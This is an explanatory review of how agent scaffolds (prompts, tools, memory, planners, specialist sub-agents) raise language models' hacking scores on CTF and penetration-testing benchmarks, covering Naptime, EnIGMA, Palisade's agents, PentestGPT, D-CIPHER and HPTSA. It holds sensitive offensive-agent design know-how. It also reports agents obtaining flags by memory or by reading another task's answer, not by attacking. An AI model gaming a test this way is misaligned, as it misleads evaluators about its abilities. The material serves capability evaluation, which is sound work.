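# How much agent scaffolding adds to a model's hacking ability

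## What a scaffold is and how its contribution is measured

An AI hacking agent is a program that looks for security flaws in computer systems and exploits them, using a large language model to decide what to do next. Security firms build these agents for penetration testing, in which a client hires them to attack its own systems to learn where they are weak. Criminals and states can run the same kind of program without permission.

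An agent consists of a trained language model and a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is everything around the model: prompts, tools, memory and control code. Many authors call it a "harness". *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a model coupled with a harness.

The share of hacking ability that comes from the scaffold, rather than the model, has practical consequences. A laboratory that tests a new model in a crude scaffold may publish a low score, and someone else may get far more out of the same model a month later with a better scaffold. Researchers use the term elicitation for drawing out what a model can already do without retraining it. If scaffolds supply most of the ability, the danger of a released model depends heavily on what other people build around it. Keeping a clever scaffold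 secret protects very little if the model supplies most of the ability.

### One turn of the loop

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) divides each turn of an agent into three steps: act, execute and update. First, the scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task and a record of earlier turns, and the model replies with text that includes an action, typically a command for a command line. The scaffold then extracts the command and runs it on a machine. Finally, it adds the output to the record. The turns repeat until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, which was 15 turns in the main Cybench experiments. That agent's record held only the last three replies and outputs, so information from turn 2 was no longer in the prompt by turn 6 unless the model had copied it into a later reply.

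*Language Agents as Hackers*, by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, prints a complete run of an agent on a capture the flag (CTF) task, in which a player proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. The flag is in a named file inside a compressed disk image. The agent unpacks the image, makes sure a suggested forensics toolkit is installed, lists the disk's partitions, searches one of them for the file, prints the file and submits the string. The command that prints the file needs the file's index number on the disk, which the model could only have guessed before the search returned it. Even the simplest scaffold lets the model see the results of its commands.

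### What each part could supply

The prompt can supply facts the model lacks. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), a study of agents on a simulated company network, the prompt identified which of two nearly identical network tools was unstable. Tools carry out the commands a model writes, since it cannot run them itself. Memory stores information for later use, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and retains nothing between calls.

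Planning is meant to keep a long attack on course. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved tasks within three or four turns or not at all. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the command with small adjustments. For this reason, some scaffolds use a separate planning component to choose the next sub-task. Checking addresses models' poor judgment of whether a long job is finished. CTF tasks probably understate the value of checking, because finding the flag already largely confirms that the task is done.

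A scaffold also sets rules for retrying, timing out and stopping, which can determine whether a run succeeds. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds on general computer tasks (not hacking) and examined the failures. One scaffold, OpenHands, ends a run after repeated identical errors. That rule cut off 55 runs, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 was reissuing an edit command with a required field missing. Another, PI, sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs hung on a final command that never returned. In the sample of error responses that the study coded, the model itself had started the repair in 180 of 192 cases, and the scaffold's main contribution was to return the error in a usable form.

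A plain agent is a model in a simple loop with general tools such as a command line. A specialised scaffold adds features made for hacking, such as security tools, expert roles and attack planning.

### The recurring test sets

Four test sets come up again and again in this field.

**InterCode-CTF** has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. The tasks lean towards general skills and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and only two are web tasks. Yang and colleagues took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each task while assembling the set. GPT-4 solved 40 of the tasks in 2023.

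Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, in six categories including cryptography and web security. Zhang and colleagues measure each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

The XBOW benchmark is a set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. The security company XBOW gave outside penetration-testing firms a list of flaw types and had them design the tasks, so that no model could have seen them in training (Waisman, 2024, *XBOW validation benchmarks*). XBOW then published the set, so newer models may have trained on it.

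**GOAD**, the Game of Active Directory, is a practice network of Windows machines running Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation. The main version has five virtual machines in three domains, according to OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory*. GOAD has many routes through it and no single flag, so *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* counted compromised accounts instead. According to the lab's documentation, Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD*, the lab is too easy to be a realistic challenge because it has so many flaws.

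### Scaffold uplift

The natural measure of a scaffold's contribution is a difference between two success rates:

U(m, s) = P(m, s) − P(m, s₀)

Here P is the share of tasks solved, m is the model, which must be the same in both terms, s is the scaffold under test and s₀ is a simpler baseline scaffold. If a model solves 60% of tasks in a specialised scaffold and 45% in a plain agent, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

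Much depends on the choice of s₀. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran GPT-5 on the XBOW benchmark in three ordinary coding agents, none of them made for hacking. On the first pass Codex solved 70 of the 104 tasks, Pi 58 and OpenCode 57. Suppose a specialised scaffold solved 80 with the same model. Its uplift would be about 10 points over Codex and 22 over OpenCode, and both figures would be correct. (Dhakal and colleagues use the name "architecture residual" for the gap between a specialised system's published score and the closest plain agent's.)

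*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a starker case from software engineering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a coding benchmark in one public scaffold and 34% in another, while GPT-5 went from 46% to 12%. Public scaffolds differ in many ways, so gaps like these do not show which component was responsible. Finding that out requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes a single component and measures the effect.

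Hacking research was slow to adopt common baselines. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers and found only one that tested its agent solely on benchmarks built by others. It recommended that researchers extend existing test sets and create baselines. Without a baseline score to subtract from a paper's P(m, s), a reader can't calculate how much the scaffold contributed.

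### Why one model's uplift need not hold for another

The formula has m in it for a reason. The figures in this table are invented:

| Invented example | Plain agent | Specialised scaffold | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Newer model | 70% | 75% | +5 points |

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. As a result, no single share of an agent's success can be credited to the scaffold. Going from the older model in a plain agent to the newer model in the specialised scaffold gains 55 points. If the model is upgraded first, it accounts for 50 of those points and the scaffold for 5. If the scaffold is upgraded first, it accounts for 30 and the model for 25. Neither order is the right one, so the scaffold's contribution can only be reported as an uplift for a stated model.

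Real interactions can be larger than that, and the same change of scaffold can help one model and hurt another. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found that moving from OpenHands to PI cut Claude Opus 5's score from 57% to 30% and raised GPT-6 Astra's from 49% to 60%. Each score comes from one counted run per task, so luck could explain part of Astra's seven-task gain, but it is less likely to explain Claude's 17-task loss. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

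An early hint of this in hacking came when Zhang and colleagues gave two models a live terminal session instead of one-off commands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Cybench rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. Cybench has only 40 tasks, though, so Claude solved one more task and GPT-4o solved three fewer.

In the invented table, uplift shrinks as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds roughly that pattern on coding tasks, where complex scaffolds generally add less to stronger models. But general strength can't be the only factor, because the same change of scaffold had opposite effects on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are both strong models.

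### What can pass for uplift

An agent's second attempt at the same task often ends differently from its first. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share solved at least once in k independent attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt therefore has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

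Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, measured the effect of repeated attempts on 85 InterCode-CTF tasks. With the same scaffold, allowing ten attempts per task instead of one raised the number of tasks solved from 40 to 53 for GPT-4 and from 26 to 43 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 still solved only 62% of the tasks, which suggests that many of the rest were beyond that agent. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, ten attempts would have solved nearly all of them.

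Retries complicate the comparison because a scaffold may restart itself after a failure, which makes the extra attempts part of its design. A fair comparison gives the baseline the same number of attempts. In practice, pass@k is roughly the right measure when an attacker can try repeatedly and see immediately what worked, while pass@1 is the right one when the target locks the attacker out after the first mistake.

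The same randomness gives any single score a margin of error. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 XBOW tasks on each of two passes, but Dhakal and colleagues found that it solved only 59 tasks both times and another 22 once. Pi solved 58 tasks on the first pass and 46 on the second. A ten-point uplift based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

Unequal budgets can mislead in a similar way. A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write during one attempt; other experiments limit turns, time or money. If a new scaffold also gets three times as many turns, we can't tell from its score how much of any improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the extra turns.

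The effect of a newer model is even easier to mistake for the effect of a better scaffold. In Dhakal and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 inside the same Codex scaffold raised the average score from 67% to 92%. Anyone who had changed the scaffold at the same time could have wrongly attributed the 25-point gain to it. The spending cap also rose from $0.75 to $5.00 per task, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 tasks within the old cap, so most of the gain seems to come from the model.

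Two papers that name the same benchmark may also have used different tasks or limits. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. Solving 40 tasks gives a score of 40% on the original set and 47% on the remaining 85. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a version in a public collection of AI tests, keeps only 78 tasks. By default it allows three wrong submissions and 50 messages, while Yang and colleagues allowed ten turns. On the XBOW benchmark, about 40 of the targets would not run until Dhakal and colleagues repaired them.

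### Floors and ceilings

Uplift also looks small when nearly all tasks are too hard or nearly all are already solved. In 2024, no model that Zhang and colleagues tested could solve, without hints, a Cybench task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. A scaffold that got an agent halfway through a harder task therefore scored zero, the same as one that made no progress. To measure partial progress, Zhang and colleagues split each task into intermediate questions and put these to the agent one at a time. The live terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 2.5 points without these questions and by 10 points (from 17.5% to 27.5%) with them.

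The ceiling is now the more pressing problem. Turtayev and colleagues' best agent solved 81 of its 85 InterCode-CTF tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 104 XBOW tasks on each pass. Only eight XBOW tasks were left, so a specialised scaffold that solved every task would have shown an uplift of only 7.7 points. The formula gives an uplift of four points for a rise from 92% to 96% and for a rise from 50% to 54%, but the first halves the failures while the second removes only 8% of them. A small uplift near the ceiling may mean that the scaffold no longer matters, or only that the test has too few hard tasks, and a harder test is needed to tell which.

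## 2023 to 2024: redesigned agents turn low hacking scores into high ones

The first tests of language models as hackers produced low scores. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on InterCode-CTF in 2023, it solved 40 tasks, half of which were general-skills exercises. It solved only 7 of 27 reverse-engineering tasks, 4 of 19 cryptography tasks and none of the 4 that involved exploiting a compiled program. GPT-3.5 and two open models received no scores because they could not consistently write commands that the scaffold could read. Yang and colleagues concluded that agents had rudimentary security knowledge but could not carry out multi-step attacks without further help.

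Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 did no better, solving 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks in DeepMind's own 2024 tests, according to Turtayev and colleagues. (Their list of the tasks that DeepMind left out implies a total of 78, so the success rate is slightly uncertain.) OpenAI tested GPT-4o on a different set of 172 tasks and gave it security tools, 30 rounds of tool use and ten attempts at each task. Even so, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often started sensibly but didn't switch strategies when its first one failed.

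Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested exploitation more directly. It used software to generate small flawed programs at random, so that no model could have memorised the answers. In the buffer overflow tests, the program copies the user's input into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the input's length, so input that is too long spills into a neighbouring variable. A model earned half a point for changing that variable and a full point for setting it to a required value. Other tests covered more varied memory errors, attacks on databases, and puzzles in which the input had to satisfy a list of conditions.

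Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow and database tests. Bhatt and colleagues judged that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. They also noticed that models that were better at coding did better at exploitation, and they expected scores to rise as general coding and reasoning improved. On this view, the low scores were mainly due to the models' own limitations.

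### Project Naptime

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, argued that much of the problem lay in the test. Meta's prompt gave the model a whole source file and asked for a single string that would break the program. The model could not write out any reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Human researchers don't work that way and would probably do badly if they had to.

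Their own scaffold, Project Naptime, followed five principles:

- The model should have room to reason at length.
- It should be able to interact with the program and learn from the results.
- It should have specialised tools like those a human researcher uses.
- Software should check automatically, and with certainty, whether an attack worked.
- The agent should make several independent attempts, because models were poor at exploring different hypotheses within one attempt.

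The tools were designed around these principles. A code browser finds where any function or variable is defined and used. A Python tool does exact calculations and builds complicated inputs. A debugger pauses the program at chosen points and shows what is in memory. A reporting tool lets the agent either report success, which triggers the automatic check, or give up. Each attempt could run for up to 16 steps.

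Glazunov and Brand reported that top scores rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflow and from 0.24 to 0.76 on advanced memory corruption, where the agent has to crash a program that contains a memory bug. Those pairs compare different numbers of attempts, and the second pair probably compares different models too. Their full results allow a fairer comparison, with the same model and the same number of attempts on both sides:

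| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Buffer overflow: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
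| Memory corruption: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 Turbo got a perfect score on the buffer overflow tests with both 10 and 20 attempts, up from 0.05 in Meta's paper. Retries clearly helped, but they can't explain most of the gain. With a single attempt, the redesigned agent raised the model's score from 0.02 to 0.71. With Meta's prompt, the model reached only 0.20 even after 20 attempts, and all of that was partial credit for inputs that happened to be about the right length.

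The memory corruption result is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with 20 attempts, but the starting score of 0.24 matches none of the four models that Glazunov and Brand tested. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Part of the rise also came from Glazunov and Brand adding AddressSanitizer to the test. This tool makes memory errors crash a program more consistently, and adding it alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32 with Meta's own prompt. In the table's memory corruption rows, the scores before and after the redesign both include AddressSanitizer.

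On that basis, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 4 points with one attempt and by 34 points with 20 attempts. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with a single attempt in Naptime than with Meta's bare prompt. The scaffold seems to have helped here mostly by making retries more effective, since 19 extra attempts added 10 points for GPT-4 Turbo with Meta's prompt and 40 points in Naptime. That helps someone looking for bugs in their own copy of a program, who can try as often as they like.

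Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the generated programs had a much easier solution than Meta intended, because one function crashed on any character that was not a letter or digit. After they removed that function, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, compared with 0.32 for Meta's prompt with the same number of attempts. That reduced the uplift to 23 points, less than half the 52 points in the headline.

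On the buffer overflow tests, the better model gained more from the scaffold. With one attempt, Naptime added 3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69 for GPT-4 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand attribute the difference to the steps an agent has to complete: it must request the source code, write valid Python, run the target and report the result, and smaller models rarely did all of this without a mistake. At least on this test in mid-2024, a model had to be fairly good before a scaffold helped it much.

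Some of the smaller models' trouble came from their prompts rather than their tools. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's told the model that it had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score at 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, a larger gain than the rest of Naptime had given it.

Glazunov and Brand did not think their agent was ready for real work. Each of these tests contains a bug that the agent can reach by typing input to the program, but much of a human researcher's job is deciding where to look in a large system. Google's later agents took on that problem in real software.

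### EnIGMA and interactive tools

EnIGMA, which Abramovich and colleagues presented in September 2024, had "interactive agent tools" that kept sessions with a debugger or remote server open between turns. The usual cycle of one command and one output doesn't suit such sessions. Someone using a debugger, for example, sets a stopping point, looks at the program's memory and then decides what to do next, all within one session.

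*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), which reused EnIGMA's interface, lists the agent's tools. In addition to shell commands and the tools of SWE-agent, a software-engineering scaffold, the agent had a debugger, a server connection, a disassembler and a decompiler, which reconstructs readable code from a compiled program. The paper also warns that a model with access to these tools won't necessarily use them regularly.

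EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks, a record at the time. Abramovich and colleagues gave much of the credit to its interactive tools, and a later version of their paper is titled *Interactive Tools Substantially Assist LM Agents in Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. The 32-task gap between EnIGMA and the GPT-4 agent of 2023 includes the effects of everything else that differed between the two studies, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of those tools.

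The 72% is also a poor guide to performance in harder contests. *CTFusion* (2026) tested EnIGMA with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in five live competitions. With three attempts per task, EnIGMA solved an average of 7.2% of tasks, compared with 5.3% for D-CIPHER, a multi-agent rival.

### Palisade's plain agents

Three months after EnIGMA, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, tried to do better with a simpler agent. They excluded interactive tools and text editors and relied on well-known prompting methods.

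Their starting point was the standard InterCode loop. The model saw the task and its last five commands with their outputs, each cut off after 500 characters, and had ten turns. From reading the logs, Turtayev and colleagues made several repairs:

- **Memory:** the model now saw its whole history, with up to 3,500 characters of each output.
- **Turns:** agents often found a flag and then ran out of turns before submitting it, so the limit rose from 10 to 12.
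- **Output format:** an OpenAI feature called "structured output" made the model's replies fit a fixed form, which led to fewer malformed commands and wrongly formatted flags.
- **Tools:** the agent ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, with the programs and Python packages that the model had been trying to use already installed.

None of these repairs involves any clever hacking. They mostly removed obstacles that had stopped the model from carrying out its own ideas.

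Turtayev and colleagues then tried four ways of organising the model's reasoning. In Plan&Solve, the model looked at the files, wrote a plan and followed it, then made a new plan before turn 6. In ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, the model wrote a brief thought before every command, taking the latest output into account. A ReAct agent using GPT-4o and ten turns solved 83% of the 85 tasks. ReAct&Plan extended this to 30 turns and added one planning step before turn 12, in which the plan was written by o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. With five attempts per task, this agent solved 81 of the 85 tasks, or 95%.

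The fourth method, Tree of Thoughts, was the most elaborate. It generated five possible commands at a time, ran each one in a fresh copy of the environment and kept the two most promising branches. It did no better than ReAct&Plan, and Turtayev and colleagues found that retrying ReAct worked better on these fairly short tasks.

They considered ReAct their most important improvement, but earlier results with it were mixed. In 2023, Yang and co-workers tried it with GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary database and command-line tasks, in the paper that introduced the InterCode framework. ReAct raised the success rate on database tasks from 47% to 59% but cut it on command-line tasks from 47% to 21%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to ReAct, because the basic loop stopped automatically once the answer was right, while the ReAct agent had to decide for itself when it was done. Still, the results suggest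 that whether a prompting method helps can depend on the model and the task.

### Which parts mattered

Turtayev and colleagues ran an ablation on their best agent, changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved (of 85) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 | −10 |
| No structured output | 73 | −8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | −4 |
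| No planning step | 78 | −3 |
| No extra software packages | 78 | −3 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | −3 |
| Plan from GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 | −2 |

Switching to a smaller model reduced the number of tasks solved by ten, more than any change to the scaffold did. Removing the planning step reduced it by only three. The most valuable scaffold component in the table was structured output, which mainly kept the model's replies in the right format. Formatting problems had also kept GPT-3.5 from scoring in 2023.

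The smaller model in the good scaffold, with o1-preview still doing the planning, solved 71 tasks, while GPT-4o in the basic loop solved 43 even with twice as many attempts, so this table doesn't show that the model matters more than the scaffold. Removing any one component from a good agent may do little harm because the others make up for it, and allowing five attempts per task also hides some of the damage. The ablation didn't test removing the retries or the thought before each command, which Turtayev and colleagues considered the most important component.

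Differences of two or three tasks could also easily be luck, so the table can't reliably rank planning against extra packages or longer time limits.

### What the rise from 29% to 95% is made of

Turtayev and colleagues compare their 95% with DeepMind's 29%, but the gap doesn't measure how much the scaffold added. DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 in its own agent on a smaller selection of tasks, while the 95% comes from GPT-4o and o1-preview with five attempts at each of 85 tasks.

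Palisade's own runs with GPT-4o, all on the same 85 tasks, give a much better estimate:

| Agent | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in the basic loop | 1 | 26 (30%) |
| GPT-4o in the basic loop | 10 | 43 (50%) |
| GPT-4o in ReAct&Plan, planning for itself | 5 | 79 (92%) |
| GPT-4o in ReAct&Plan, with o1-preview planning | 5 | 81 (95%) |

The closest comparison is between the second and third rows, which use the same model and tasks. The redesigned agent solved 36 more tasks, a gain of about 42 percentage points, with half as many attempts. The stronger planner added two more tasks.

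The redesigned agent had 150 turns per task, in five attempts of 30, against 100 for the basic loop. But the ablation suggests that the extra turns were not decisive, because the agent still solved 77 tasks with only ten turns per attempt, or 50 in all. That version presumably never reached the planning step, which comes before turn 12, so it may also have run without any help from o1-preview. If so, GPT-4o alone went from 43 tasks to 77 with half as many turns as the basic loop.

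A better model could provide part of the same improvement. In the basic loop with a single attempt, o1-preview solved 49 tasks, 23 more than GPT-4o, possibly because it already reasons before it acts, as ReAct's prompts make GPT-4o do. Turtayev and colleagues did not test o1-preview as the main model in ReAct, so their results don't show how much ReAct would have improved its score.

GPT-4, the oldest of the three, beat GPT-4o by 14 tasks on a single attempt in the basic loop. Testing only in that loop would have made GPT-4o look like a much weaker hacker than GPT-4.

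### Had the models seen the answers?

Solutions to public competition tasks like those in InterCode-CTF often circulate online. Turtayev and colleagues grew suspicious of their results when an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck and submitted flags from other tasks. In another case, an agent working on task 16 visited a web address from task 54 and returned that task's flag, even though the address wasn't in task 16's files.

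To check, Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which they interpreted as a sign that the tasks were easy, and the other two took longer. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the test set, and that this might help explain why GPT models started from higher scores than Gemini. They still believed the gains from better agent design were genuine.

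Memorised flags can't account for most of the uplift. Even if all nine tasks were worthless as evidence and only the redesigned agent had benefited from them, it would still have solved 70 of the remaining 76 tasks, against 43 for the basic loop. The check would not have caught cases where the model remembered how to solve a task but not the flag, and a better scaffold gives the model more chances to use that memory. Naptime's results are less likely to be affected by this, because Meta's programs were randomly generated.

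In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) later examined 1,056 flags that six newer models had recovered across four test sets. On InterCode-CTF, the median model had demonstrably carried out an attack for only 64% of the flags it found. Some of the rest were legitimate, since a model can sometimes work out a flag by reasoning alone. Across all four sets, the usual cause of the unsupported cases was a flag left where the agent could simply read it, which accounted for 151 cases, compared with 17 in which the model remembered the answer or looked it up.

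A correct flag can be weak evidence of hacking ability. In one InterCode-CTF run, the task required a program that the agent could not download because the network address did not resolve. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, still produced the correct flag, and its output described the challenge as well known.

### The claim that models were under-elicited

Naptime and Palisade's study both led to the criticism that earlier evaluations had failed to elicit what the models could already do. Starting from this criticism, Petrov and Volkov (2025) proposed paying outside teams to compete at getting the most out of AI systems, in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They cited both of Naptime's headline gains, along with a rise on InterCode-CTF from 40% to 92% in five weeks. They attributed the 40% to GPT-4o, but it was GPT-4's score in 2023. The 50% that GPT-4o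 reached in the basic loop with ten attempts is a better baseline, and the gap to 92% is still very large.

The accusation seems right for these tests. Palisade's two agents both used GPT-4o, and Meta's prompt and Naptime were both tested with GPT-4 Turbo. Five weeks of fairly ordinary engineering was enough to show that the low scores were far below the limit of those models' abilities.

Turtayev and colleagues' further claim, that strong performance doesn't require interactive tools, depends much more on the choice of tasks. In March 2025 Palisade entered its agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a large public competition in which about two-thirds of the 62 challenges required interaction with an external machine. ReAct&Plan solved 2 challenges. An entry based on Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, solved 5, and the best AI entry, from a team called CAI, solved 20. Petrov and Volkov blamed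 Palisade's poor results on scaffolds not designed to work with external machines. The entries differed in other ways too, so the gap in scores doesn't measure the effect of that ability alone, but a scaffold that came close to a perfect score on one test set lacked something necessary for another.

Developers and governments have since accepted that tests can understate a model's hacking ability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes its results as probable lower bounds, because more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise them substantially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests found.

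By mid-2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report described InterCode-CTF as largely saturated, and OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high-school challenges for the same reason. Google had used only a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a prompt to plan, though it allowed many attempts. Later that year, according to *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025), GPT-5 took 35 minutes to solve a cryptography challenge that only 32 of 368 human teams had solved.

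## 2024 to 2025: planners and teams of specialist agents

By the end of 2024, simple agents could solve nearly all of the InterCode-CTF tasks, but those tasks were mostly short. Breaking into a website or a company network can take hundreds of commands, many of which produce nothing useful. For these longer tasks, several research groups built scaffolds that divide the work between model instances with separate contexts. Usually a planner keeps track of the whole attack and chooses the next sub-task, and an executor carries it out.

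### Why one agent struggles with a long attack

In an early study, *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard attack 13 practice machines. A human tester typed in each command the model suggested and reported the result. The models handled single steps fairly well, such as scanning a machine for open services and interpreting the output, but often failed to connect one step with another. The most common cause of failure was lost context, which occurred 74 times across 195 trials.

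The output of a single scanning tool may be thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. When the record of an attack becomes longer than the model can read at once, the scaffold has to cut part of it, and the model may need that part later. Deng and colleagues argued that a larger limit would help only partly, because models tend to focus on the most recent text even when the whole record fits.

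That tendency contributes to a second problem. The models pursued their latest lead until they had exhausted it and seldom went back to earlier ones. On one practice machine, getting in required using a file-transfer service together with a website that displayed the same files. GPT-4 found that it could upload files but never connected this with the website. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) reports the same difficulty in autonomous agents. After trying one type of flaw, a single agent has trouble backing out and trying another.

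Attacks that cross several machines make all of this worse, because a password from one machine may become useful only much later, on another. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that ran 108 commands on a simulated company network. Its record grew to 54,000 tokens, and one command added more than 30,000 characters, mostly file paths.

### PentestGPT's task tree

Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT, which runs three model sessions. The reasoning session maintains a "task tree", an outline of the attack that marks each item as done, failed or still to do. After every result, it updates the tree, checks that only the lowest-level items have changed, lists the open tasks and picks the most promising one. A second session, which starts fresh for each sub-task, turns that choice into exact commands. A third condenses long tool outputs. A human still ran the commands,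 so PentestGPT was an assistant rather than an autonomous agent.

With GPT-4, PentestGPT broke into 8 of the 13 machines and completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone, which broke into 5 machines. The paper's abstract reports a 228.6% increase over GPT-3.5. Both percentages fit a single PentestGPT score of 138 sub-tasks, so the larger one probably compares GPT-4 with the scaffold to GPT-3.5 without it, and therefore includes the difference between the two models.

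The ablation suggests that the task tree is the most important part. Without it, PentestGPT completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 managed alone. Deng and colleagues found that the detailed instructions from the second session cluttered the conversation without the tree to organize it. With the tree but without the session that writes commands, PentestGPT did only slightly better than GPT-4 alone. Removing the session that condenses outputs made little difference. No version broke into either of the two hard machines, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the scaffold adding no new knowledge of security flaws.

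### How a planner hands over a sub-task

Later systems removed the human and let the planner start executors itself. Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *D-CIPHER*, lay out the whole exchange for their CTF system:

1. The planner explores the task for a few turns, writes a plan and calls a "delegate" function with a description of one sub-task. The scaffold then pauses the planner.
2. The scaffold starts a new executor with an empty history. The executor receives the details of the challenge, the sub-task and some tips on useful tools. It sees nothing of earlier executors' work except what the planner has put in the description.
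3. The executor runs commands for up to 100 rounds. Its prompt shows only the last five commands and their outputs, but keeps all the reasoning that the model has written along the way.
4. When the executor finishes or gets stuck, it writes a summary of what it did and found. The scaffold shuts it down and adds the summary to the planner's history. The raw outputs and the executor's reasoning never reach the planner.
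5. The planner's prompt contains every earlier plan, sub-task and summary. It revises the plan and delegates again, within a limit of 30 rounds.

One task provided a file of apparently random numbers that encoded a QR code. The planner first had executors examine the file, and they returned short descriptions of its contents. The planner then delegated converting the file and extracting the flag.

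All the agents share one virtual machine, so files and installed programs remain after the scaffold discards an agent's conversation. The planner can run commands, but Udeshi and colleagues gave it no tools for creating files or decompiling programs, to prevent it from trying to solve the whole challenge itself.

The summary is the obvious weak point, because a clue that an executor leaves out doesn't reach the planner. Udeshi and colleagues counted a task as solved if the flag appeared anywhere in any agent's conversation, to allow for executors that found it but failed to pass it on. This is a reasonable measure of hacking skill, but it hides some of the failures that the hand-off causes.

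### HPTSA's team of experts

The best-known case for teams is HPTSA, the system that Zhu and colleagues presented in 2024. The name stands for "hierarchical planning and task-specific agents". It has three layers:

- **The planner** explores a website and decides which pages and kinds of flaw to try.
- **The team manager** chooses which expert to send. It also collects the results of earlier runs, so it can send the same expert again with better instructions.
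- **Six expert agents** carry out the attacks. Four specialise in one type of web flaw each, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. One uses the ZAP vulnerability scanner, and the last is a general web hacker.

Each expert had its own prompt and five or six documents about its speciality. All of them could use a browser and a command line.

Zhu and colleagues tested HPTSA on 14 real flaws in copies of web applications, without describing the flaws to the agents. All 14 had become public after GPT-4's training data ended. The researchers call this the "zero-day" setting because the flaws were new to the attacker's model, although they were already public.

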